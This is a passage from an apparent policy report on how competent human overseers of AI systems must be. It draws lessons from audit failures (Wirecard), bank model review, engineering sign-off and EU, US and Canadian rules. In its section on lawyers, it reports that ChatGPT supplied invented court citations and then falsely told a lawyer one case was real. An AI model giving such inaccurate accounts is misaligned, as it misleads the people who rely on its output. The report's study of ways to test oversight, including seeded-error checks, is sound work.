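More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, just as a second explanation from an AI system may add little to the first. The auditor also has to consider whether her test could detect the error she is worried about. To find invented sales, she can start with the sales ledger and look for proof of delivery. To find debts the company left out, she has to start elsewhere, such as with bills it paid after the end of the year. An overseer who checks only the items an AI system flagged will likewise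 miss any it should have flagged but didn't.

When two sources conflict, the auditor must do the work needed to resolve the conflict. This requires professional scepticism, which means a questioning mind and critical assessment of evidence. The PCAOB's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* lists scepticism, independence and competence among the profession's basic principles. Some auditors have fallen well short of scepticism. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes auditors who responded to a risk of fraud only by asking questions, and enforcement cases in which auditors allegedly ignored red flags.

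Outside confirmation is one of an auditor's strongest tools. The auditor writes to the client's bank or customer, asks what its own records show, and receives the reply directly. She has to control the exchange, because a client who supplies a false address or forwards the reply could forge it.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trustee accounts in Asia. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that documents recording deposits with them were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

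EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for several of those years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums that Wirecard claimed to hold there. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly managed the bank accounts. EY described the affair as an elaborate fraud involving several parties. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

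The documents appeared to come from outside the company, but they had reached EY through people who could have falsified them. AS 1105 did not govern this German audit, but it addresses the same weakness. When a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, auditors must understand where it came from and how the company handled it. They must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. The standard does not require auditors to be experts at spotting forgeries, so it is more important that they obtain evidence directly.

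An AI agent's output can contain similar second-hand evidence, such as a quotation from a contract or a screenshot of test results. An overseer can check this evidence at its source by opening the contract or rerunning the tests, as EY could have done by writing to the bank.

### How often audits lack sufficient evidence

PCAOB inspectors find breaches by reviewing a selection of completed audits. The PCAOB's report on Deloitte (2026) describes the most serious findings, listed in Part I.A, as cases where the firm issued its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. The figures below for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) come from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, and those for all firms come from Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority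 of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) covers audits of brokerage firms, and Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), reports on its own inspections.

| Audits inspected | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four, United States | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| All firms, United States | Nearly half | 39% | – |
| Brokerage firms, United States | – | Over 75% | 66% |
| Canada | 34% | 24% | 23% |

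The rows do not all count the same kind of fault, and US inspectors choose which audits to inspect largely by risk, so the figures do not show how common deficiencies are across all audits.

The Big Four's improvement in 2025 is also hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that improvement sped up as the deficiency rate approached zero, when it might have been expected to slow. The results came from a "mostly reconstituted board and inspection program", according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 actions against auditors by the PCAOB and SEC in 2025, down from 58 the year before. The audits may have improved, or the inspectors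 may have become more lenient, though they still found serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they inspected at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton.

Inspectors judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for her opinion, so they can find an audit deficient even if the opinion was right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from an industry body, states that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led the company to correct its published accounts.

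Employers could judge AI overseers in the same way. They could draw a random sample of approved outputs and check whether the file for each contains evidence that did not come from the system. This would expose an overseer who approves everything, even if nearly all the approvals are correct. Overseers would have to record what they checked, but employers would still need seeded errors to test whether they understood what they saw.

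### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose on their investments. In 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on checking such models, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

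Effective challenge depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Incentives to find faults are stronger when challengers are separate from the developers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence included technical knowledge and modelling skills. Challengers needed influence, through formal authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers, so that someone would act on what they found.

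The guidance also explains why a model's users are unreliable at challenging it. They tend to question the parts that affect their own results, and they are less likely to object to an error that benefits them. For example, a lending manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans may complain about a model that rejects too many applicants but not about one that approves too many. An overseer who also uses the system may have the same bias, even with excellent technical skills.

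JPMorgan Chase had a model review group when its London traders lost more than $6 billion in 2012. Early that year, the bank had adopted a new model that sharply reduced the estimated risk of the traders' portfolio. The bank's internal investigation later found that a spreadsheet had miscalculated relative changes in rates by dividing the difference between the old and new values by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet's method would give 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%. The error halved the apparent changes and made the portfolio look safer.

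Recalculating one row by hand could have revealed the mistake, but the bank found it only after it had stopped using the model. Its investigators found that the traders' unit had pressed for quick approval, which may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The faulty model did not cause the losses by itself, but the case shows that competent reviewers can be less effective when they lack influence.

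### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which reviewers should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But it places less weight on separating reviewers from developers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

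This has some merit, because a separate department can do poor work and a rigorous reviewer can sit near the developers. But the JPMorgan case is a reason for caution, since organisational pressure can make a review less rigorous. The new guidance does warn about conflicting incentives between developers and validators.

The guidance is also less binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not receive the code or data, but the guidance still recommends validating the model and regularly comparing its outputs with what later happens. The bank can make that comparison without relying on the vendor's account.

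The guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide on suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. The OCC said in its notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of them.

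The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. It covers AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence", and focuses on generative and agentic systems. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider whether a human reviewer has the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop an action. They may also treat a high volume of approvals as a sign of weak oversight. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" more independent validation.

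These criteria resemble the 2011 idea of competence and influence. But the framework creates no new requirements, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it. It also has no test of whether a particular reviewer is competent.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework departs from conventional validation in that a bank may have to keep testing a system, rather than validate it once, if its answers vary or its behaviour changes after a vendor's update.

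### Responsible charge in engineering

US states license professional engineers, who sign and seal plans to take responsibility for them. An engineer may seal only work done under her "responsible charge", which generally means that she directed and personally supervised it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans prepared without their direction and control.

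Under the society's position statement on responsible charge, an engineer who only reviews finished drawings, without having taken part in the design, does not meet its definition. State rules differ, and some allow an engineer to adopt another person's work after a thorough check. Under the society's stricter definition, an engineer responsible for an AI-produced design has to set the requirements, choose the main assumptions and make the engineering decisions as the design develops.

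In Case 24-02, from 2024, the society's ethics board considered an engineer who had used AI-assisted software to draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure and reviewed them only superficially. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local rules. The board accepted the use of such software in principle, but found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the design. The board's opinions guide the profession, while state licensing boards decide on discipline.

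Licensing boards often learn of breaches from complaints or after something has failed. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, long rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so each walkway's connections to the rods carried only its own load. The steel fabricator proposed two sets of shorter rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections.

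The engineering firm stamped the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections could carry the load. The engineers argued that designing the connections was the fabricator's job, but Missouri's licensing authorities held them responsible, and two of them lost their Missouri licences. The original connections also fell short of the building code, so with a proper calculation the engineers would have found a problem in either the original or the revised design.

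The case supports the strict view of responsible charge, because a reviewer who comes in at the end can easily assume somebody else did the difficult calculation. It also shows the limits of a seal, from which the builders could tell who was responsible but not whether anyone had checked the work.

### Lawyers and invented citations

In Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline and filed a document citing court decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the reply that it was, and that the cases could be found in well-known legal databases. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyer had tried to verify the citation by asking the system that produced it, when he could have looked for the case in one of those databases.

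Federal court rules treat a lawyer's signature on a filing as a statement that she has made a reasonable inquiry. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how existing professional duties apply to generative AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but before filing a document she must review the AI's output, including citations, and correct any errors. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state disciplinary bodies enforce the duties it describes.

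Some judges have since imposed heavier penalties. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case (Johnson v. Dunn) because their filings contained false citations from ChatGPT, though only one of the three had used it. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in Noland v. Land of the Free because 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions in his opening brief were invented.

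The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it listed more than 500 decisions from around the world, many involving people who represented themselves. The database shows that the problem persists, but not what share of AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because it includes only material that a court noticed.

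Judges and opposing lawyers find most of these errors by looking up the citations. Legal filings are unusual because an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes and public records make the search easy. Even so, the opposing lawyers in the California case did not alert the court to the false quotations. A hospital or lender that uses AI often has no such opponent, so an error that the overseer misses may go unnoticed for longer.

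### Independent evidence and independent people

"Independence" can describe the evidence, as in an independent check, or the person examining it, and either kind can exist without the other. A person is independent of the developer if she has no financial or other tie that could influence her judgment.

An engineer who works for a developer might compare its scan-reading software with diagnoses that doctors later established without it. Her evidence is independent of the software's explanations, but she has a stake in the result and might choose easy cases or keep quiet about a bad result. A university researcher with no ties to the developer doesn't have that stake, but if she rates the software by reading its own reports, her evidence still comes from the software. EY's audits of Wirecard went wrong in a similar way, because an audit firm can be formally independent of its client and still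 depend on documents that come through the client.

Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses the work of a specialist hired by the company, such as a property valuer, evaluates the specialist and the work separately. The auditor assesses the valuer's ability and whether the company could influence her conclusions, and also tests the data, assumptions and methods behind the valuation. The more influence the company has over the valuer, the more persuasive the evidence must be. The auditor may still use the work of a valuer with ties to the company, but must check the valuation even if she has none.

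The same approach would suit AI oversight. A certificate could show that an overseer knows how to find independent evidence, since an examiner can watch her do it. Her personal independence is not a skill and can change when she takes a new job or buys shares, so her employer would have to manage it through disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A finance director who lies to an auditor risks a fine, the loss of her career or prison, but audit rules still treat her word as insufficient. An AI model cannot be sued or punished for a false report. The developer may be liable for what it says about the model, and the organisation that uses the model may be liable for harm the model causes, but neither liability guarantees that a particular answer is true. An overseer therefore has less reason to accept a model's word than an auditor has to accept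 a director's.

A model is easier to examine than a finance director in one respect, because an overseer can often run it on altered cases and compare the answers. An auditor cannot have the director repeat the same year with different sales figures.

Auditors' use of outside confirmation is harder to copy in AI oversight. A bank that answers an auditor has its own records of the client's account and may be liable for a false reply, while a second AI model has no separate record to consult. A lender that wants to confirm that a system has read an applicant's income correctly would do better to ask the employer than a second model.

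## Laws that require qualified people to supervise automated systems

Auditors and engineers follow rules that their professions developed over decades, but AI overseers have no such profession, so lawmakers have had to decide what to require of them. Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with the competence of people who work with AI. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop systems or sell them under their own name, to build high-risk systems that people can oversee. Article 26 requires deployers of those systems, such as hospitals and employers, to choose suitable overseers. Article 4 covers general AI literacy and is not limited to high-risk systems.

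### The five abilities in Article 14

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints Article 14 in full. The fourth paragraph of Article 14 requires the provider to supply a high-risk system so that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The first is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. The radiologist who uses software to find bleeds would need to know, for example, that calcium deposits can cause false alarms. This comes closest to requiring independent evaluation, since a system often fails to report its own anomalies. But the article doesn't specify what evidence she should use to detect them.

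Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak requirement, because people can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper treats these errors as a failure of the awareness provision, but the clinicians may have been aware of the risk.

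The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Those tools could include overlays and confidence scores, which are explanations from the system itself. A radiologist who reads a score of 94% as a 94% chance of a bleed has interpreted the output correctly, even if the score is badly calibrated and there is no bleed. A provider might try to meet this requirement by adding more explanations, which could make overseers more likely to accept errors.

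The last two abilities concern intervention. An overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and must also be able to stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. Finding out whether an overseer would know when to stop the system is much harder than testing the stop button, which an inspector can do in minutes.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work. The rule is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring an independent check, but two people who see the same photographs and the same high match score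 may make the same mistake.

### Competence, training, authority and support

The provider seldom meets the people who will oversee its system, so the deployer has to choose them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

The sentence lists competence and training separately, so a course certificate should not be enough by itself. This distinction matters because ChatGPT still misled trained physicians in Pakistan. The article does not define "support", but it could reasonably include time to check outputs and access to original records.

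Deployers may organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has identified. Some freedom is sensible, because a radiologist and the parent of a child with an insulin pump need different skills. This freedom also means that every deployer sets its own standard of competence.

Other parts of Article 26 could help an overseer check a system independently. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and an overseer could compare those logs with the system's account of its work. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. But the deployer monitors the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so if they omit a type of failure, the overseer may never learn to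 look for it.

### A weaker duty of AI literacy

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's experience and training and the setting in which they use the system. Under the amended article, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

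Lawmakers explained in the regulation's introductory recitals that the old duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened small ones. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives. These measures may help companies design courses, but an employer can now comply with Article 4 even if some of its staff learn very little.

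An employer that uses hiring software must support a manager's AI literacy, but need not guarantee a result. The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so if she oversees the software, the employer will also have to ensure that she has the necessary competence. A general literacy course could satisfy the literacy duty but fall well short of the competence duty.

### When the rules apply

The literacy duty already applies, but the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI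 Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so unfinished standards will not automatically delay the rules again.

Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, if a private clinic starts using high-risk scan-reading software in July 2028 and the design never changes significantly, Article 26 would not require the clinic to assign a competent overseer to it. According to Legal 500, the recitals apply this test to each type and model, which suggests that later copies of an unchanged product could be exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

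This exemption is hard to justify for oversight, because old software can fail as badly as new software and a deployer can train its staff without changing the design.

### What guidance and draft standards add

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. Datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that they do not cover compliance with the requirements for those systems. They therefore add no guidance on how competent an overseer must be.

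The draft does affect who needs a qualified overseer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes a narrower rule, that a person who cannot in fact overturn the output has no effect on the classification. On that reading, a company might argue that a capable overseer takes its system out of the high-risk class. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system that only directs a person to relevant data may qualify for an exemption for preparatory tasks, but one that makes a specific recommendation does not, even if a person makes the final decision.

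More useful guidance should follow. The Omnibus added Article 26, alongside Article 14, to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but set no deadline for that part.

European standards bodies are also working on oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published in August 2026 for comment until 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. That scope seems better suited to showing suppliers how to design a system for oversight than to showing a hospital how good its radiologists must be at catching errors.

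DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, which was open for comment until February 2026. National authorities have started to issue their own guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, wrote its *Human oversight guideline* to help companies until the European standards are ready, but the recommendations are not binding. Other draft standards cover the competence of individuals and are best grouped with the voluntary credentials that some organisations now sell.

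### Government rules in the United States and Canada

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary but addresses competence more directly than the AI Act. One provision, MAP 3.4 (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4*), calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for making operators and practitioners proficient. The suggested actions include identifying the skills operators need, developing training on a system's known limitations, and creating procedures to certify people to operate it "within defined contexts of use". Such certification resembles a pilot's type rating or a reactor operator's licence for one plant.

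The commentary on MAP 3.4 also supports the view that good domain experts need little extra training. It says that doctors who use AI probably do not need to know data science, and that the challenge is to use their medical expertise, not to teach them what AI can do. This is sensible guidance on course content, but it does not show that medical expertise protects doctors against wrong advice, which often misled even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. MAP 3.4 also has no pass mark, and an organisation could assess its training process without ever testing a trainee.

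In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which is binding on US federal agencies and replaced a 2024 memorandum. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people who operate these systems have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret and act on the output. They had a year to put this and other minimum practices in place, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless an official grants a waiver. The memorandum goes further than the AI Act's text by requiring assessment, but each agency decides what to assess and how.

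Canada adjusts its training duties to the stakes. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the Treasury Board, which issued it, has revised it several times. A department first completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. The 2023 version has these requirements:

| Impact level | Training | Who makes the final decision |
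|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | None | The system may |
| II (moderate) | Documentation on how the system is designed and works | The system may |
| III (high) | Documentation and completed training courses | A person |
| IV (very high) | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them | A person |

The scale requires the most training where mistakes do the most harm, and repeating courses makes sense because people forget. But even at the highest level, the department has to verify only that staff completed the training, so someone who approves every wrong output could still meet the requirement.

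### Rules that name a qualification

Some older or more specialised rules are more specific about who may supervise an automated system. Since 2021, Germany has allowed driverless vehicles on approved public routes if each has a human "technical supervisor" available. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously, but decides whether to approve the manoeuvre a vehicle proposes when it cannot continue by itself. The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the vehicle and respond when it reports a fault.

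A 2022 ordinance sets out the supervisor's qualifications. She needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, along with training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. An authority can easily check these documents, but it is less clear that an engineering degree makes someone better at judging within seconds whether a bus can safely pass a parked lorry. The law also requires the vehicle to supply the data she needs for that judgment. If its sensors have missed a cyclist, she may have no way to know unless the data include a camera image that shows the cyclist.

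Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms, has required people to register with it if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or if they supervise that work from day to day. They must pass the Series 57 examination for securities traders, which has 50 multiple-choice questions. Junior programmers who only carry out someone else's design generally do not have to register.

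FINRA's rule has an advantage over the German one because it requires an examination instead of relying on diplomas. It also ensures that at least one person behind each strategy knows the market rules. But the examination covers trading, reporting and record-keeping, and a candidate can pass it without finding a fault in an algorithm. The rule is also aimed more at people who build systems than at those who watch them run.

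US drone regulation may be moving away from individual qualifications. Under the existing rules for small commercial drones, a certified remote pilot who has passed a knowledge test is directly responsible for the flight. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed separate rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would make the company responsible for safe operation under a permit or certificate. An operations supervisor would be in charge of all the company's flights, and a flight coordinator would oversee individual ones, but neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. The company would have to train them and make sure they are qualified.

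This makes sense where one person oversees many highly automated drones and has little chance to correct any of them by hand. The company controls the software, staffing and maintenance, so it can reduce risks that a pilot cannot. But a company short of staff would be judging the competence of its own coordinators, a conflict of interest that also arises when nuclear plants examine their own operators.

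California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, covers outside auditors of AI systems, not overseers. It would require auditors to enrol in a public register before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and would create a way to report their misconduct. The register would let customers see who an auditor is and help the state identify bad auditors. However, auditors would not be tested when they enrol, so registration would not show that an auditor can find faults in a system or does so without relying on the developer's account.

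The table compares the rules. None of them requires an overseer to show that she can catch a system's errors.

| Rule | Who is covered | Competence named | Whether anyone must test it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Five abilities that the system must make possible | No test of individual overseers | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
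| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | No | Mostly national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | AI literacy, at no specific level | No | Mostly national authorities |
| NIST, MAP 3.4 | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Proficiency, as the organisation defines it | Suggested | Nobody |
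| M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | Ability to interpret and act on the output | Yes, by a method the agency chooses | The agencies and the Office of Management and Budget |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | Knowledge of the system, rising with its impact | Only whether staff completed the training, at level IV | Departments and the Treasury Board |
| German rules | Technical supervisors of driverless vehicles | Technical qualification, manufacturer's training and driving licence | Authorities can check the documents | Federal and state transport authorities |
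| FINRA registration | People who design trading algorithms or supervise the design | Knowledge of trading rules | Yes, by written examination | FINRA |
| FAA proposal (2025) | Companies that fly drones beyond sight | Training and qualification for each role | Left largely to the company | FAA |
| AB 1405 | Outside auditors of AI systems | No examined standard | No | A California state agency |

### A checklist or an experiment

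Langer and colleagues describe two ways an inspector could judge whether a company's oversight of an AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, complies with the AI Act. They do not test either one.

The inspector can turn Article 14 into a checklist for an auditor. The paper's examples include whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to trust AI too much, whether she has had adequate training on the system's limitations, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick, and auditors already examine software and other products this way. But a company could satisfy every item even if its overseers approve everything.

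It would also be hard to decide when the list was complete. Langer and colleagues note that items could cover the overseer's skills, maximum shift length and countless other matters, at any level of detail. How often the auditor should repeat the exercise is not settled either.

The alternative is to measure whether oversight works. Overseers monitor the system for a set period, and researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can insert known errors and use signal detection measures to assess how well overseers spot them. A company could also compare two designs, such as one with explanations and one without, and keep the one under which people catch more errors.

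Such tests produce much better evidence, but specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction must design them and interpret the results. Findings from one setting may not hold in another, and a new version of the system or a change of staff may make them outdated. Neither method solves the problem of disputed answers, such as whether a hiring result is fair.

The paper gives no costs, but a rough calculation shows the difference in staff time. If the company has 20 overseers and each judges 200 prepared cases at five minutes a case, the test takes about 17 hours per person, or 333 hours in all. Repeating it after each of three updates in a year would take another 1,000 hours. A checklist that took each overseer an hour would take 20 hours each time.

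An inspector could save time by testing the overseers as a group instead of individually. The company could mix 50 seeded errors into their normal work, so that each person received two or three, which would add about four hours of work in total. With a pass mark of 45 out of 50, a group that catches only 80% of errors would rarely pass. The result would show whether the company's oversight works as a whole, but it would not certify any individual, because an overseer who approved everything would miss only two or three errors and the group could still pass.

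Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it could miss the worst cases. A company whose overseers approve outputs without checking them can still have perfect training records, so its checklist result would be clear and nobody would order a test. A safer rule would require tests wherever a missed error could cause serious harm, and at some other companies chosen at random.

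Without a concrete standard of either kind, small companies cannot tell whether they comply, and almost any oversight arrangement might pass. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can justify nearly any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible.

### What an authority can observe

Records of appointments and training show little about whether an overseer can override a system when necessary. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator enforcing a competence requirement can verify that ability no better than a customer can.

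A recent case gives this some support. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An authority that looked only at staffing and training records would have seen nothing wrong, because the records would have shown people assigned to check the answers.

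The documents that authorities receive may not help them much, because deployers write these accounts of their own oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Certain deployers must complete this assessment before they use a high-risk system, and they will have to send the results to the authorities. The Act requires the assessment to describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight.

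Authorities can sometimes observe real oversight, so the argument is too strong if it means that they never can. Airport regulators learn how well screeners perform from their responses to fictitious threats, and the US nuclear regulator can examine operators in a simulator. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office has the power to inspect premises, order access to AI systems and appoint independent experts for the systems it supervises. It could use these powers to arrange a test with seeded errors. But it supervises deployers only when they, or a company in the same group, also provide the system. National authorities are responsible for most hospitals and employers, and they may lack the staff or expertise for the task.

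*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* proposes that companies prove their ability through contracts instead. A provider of human backup would promise to pay the customer if the backup failed, which would be an expensive promise for a provider whose staff could not do the job. The payment would have to allow for failures that the customer cannot prove:

smallest payment that fully compensates = value at stake ÷ chance of proving the failure

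If £100,000 is at stake and the customer could prove only half of all failures, the provider would have to promise at least £200,000. The provider must also have the money to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment larger than the loss. The paper, whose author runs a compliance firm, acknowledges that no court is known to have accepted maintaining human ability as a reason to enforce such a payment. Such a contract would also do little for a rejected job applicant or a patient, who is usually not a party to it.

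## Credentials on offer and proposals for certifying AI overseers

The law leaves most employers to decide whether an overseer is competent, so a certificate would save them a lot of work. Professional bodies and training companies already offer several certificates for people who govern, audit or advise on AI, and at least one course has human oversight in its title. Such a certificate is evidence only of what its holder had to do to get it.

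### How to build a sound certificate

ISO/IEC 17024, *Conformity assessment* (2026), sets international rules for organisations that certify people. The third edition, published in March 2026, replaced the 2012 edition. A certifier can follow the standard voluntarily and ask a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, to confirm that it does.

The standard defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and a qualification as demonstrated education, training or work experience. A radiologist's medical degree is therefore a qualification, while her ability to catch errors made by the software that screens head scans for her is part of her competence.

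To certify a radiologist to oversee software that flags scans, a certifier would start with a job analysis. It would watch radiologists at work, list their tasks and ask which mistakes do the most harm. The tasks might include searching scans that the software has not flagged and reporting suspected faults to the safety team. The software's supplier should not decide the list alone. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a UK government series, concludes that certification works only if it takes account of a broad range of views.

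The certifier then defines the scope, which is the specific jobs, roles or functions that a certified person can perform competently. "Oversees AI systems" is too broad to examine, but an examiner could collect suitable cases for "reviews head scans that software has screened for bleeds".

The 2012 edition allowed written, oral, practical and observational examinations, as long as results were comparable between sittings. The obvious choice for AI overseers is a performance test with planted errors, a pass mark for catching them and a limit on false alarms. Each sitting would need new cases of similar difficulty, or early candidates could tell later ones what to look for.

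Certifiers also have to keep training separate from certification. A trainer who examines her own students has a reason to pass them, and she may teach them the answers. The 2012 edition let one organisation both train and certify people, but treated this as a threat to impartiality. The certifier could not require candidates to take its own course if an equivalent one existed, and a trainer normally had to wait two years before examining someone she had taught. The new edition still has a clause on the subject.

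Finally, the certifier decides how long the certificate lasts and when to suspend it, withdraw it or reduce its scope. If the radiologist's hospital replaced the software, for example, the certifier could suspend her certificate until she passed a test on the new product.

The main new subject in the 2026 edition is the certifier's own use of AI. According to Global ACI, an international association of accreditation bodies, certifiers must monitor and validate what AI tools produce, keep appropriate human oversight and make sure that staff are competent to use the tools. The US accreditation body ANAB lists assessment, remote invigilation and appeals among the activities that AI may affect. A certifier that used a language model to mark overseers' answers would itself need to find competent overseers for that model. Accredited certifiers have until 31 March 2029 to move to the new edition.

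### What existing credentials test

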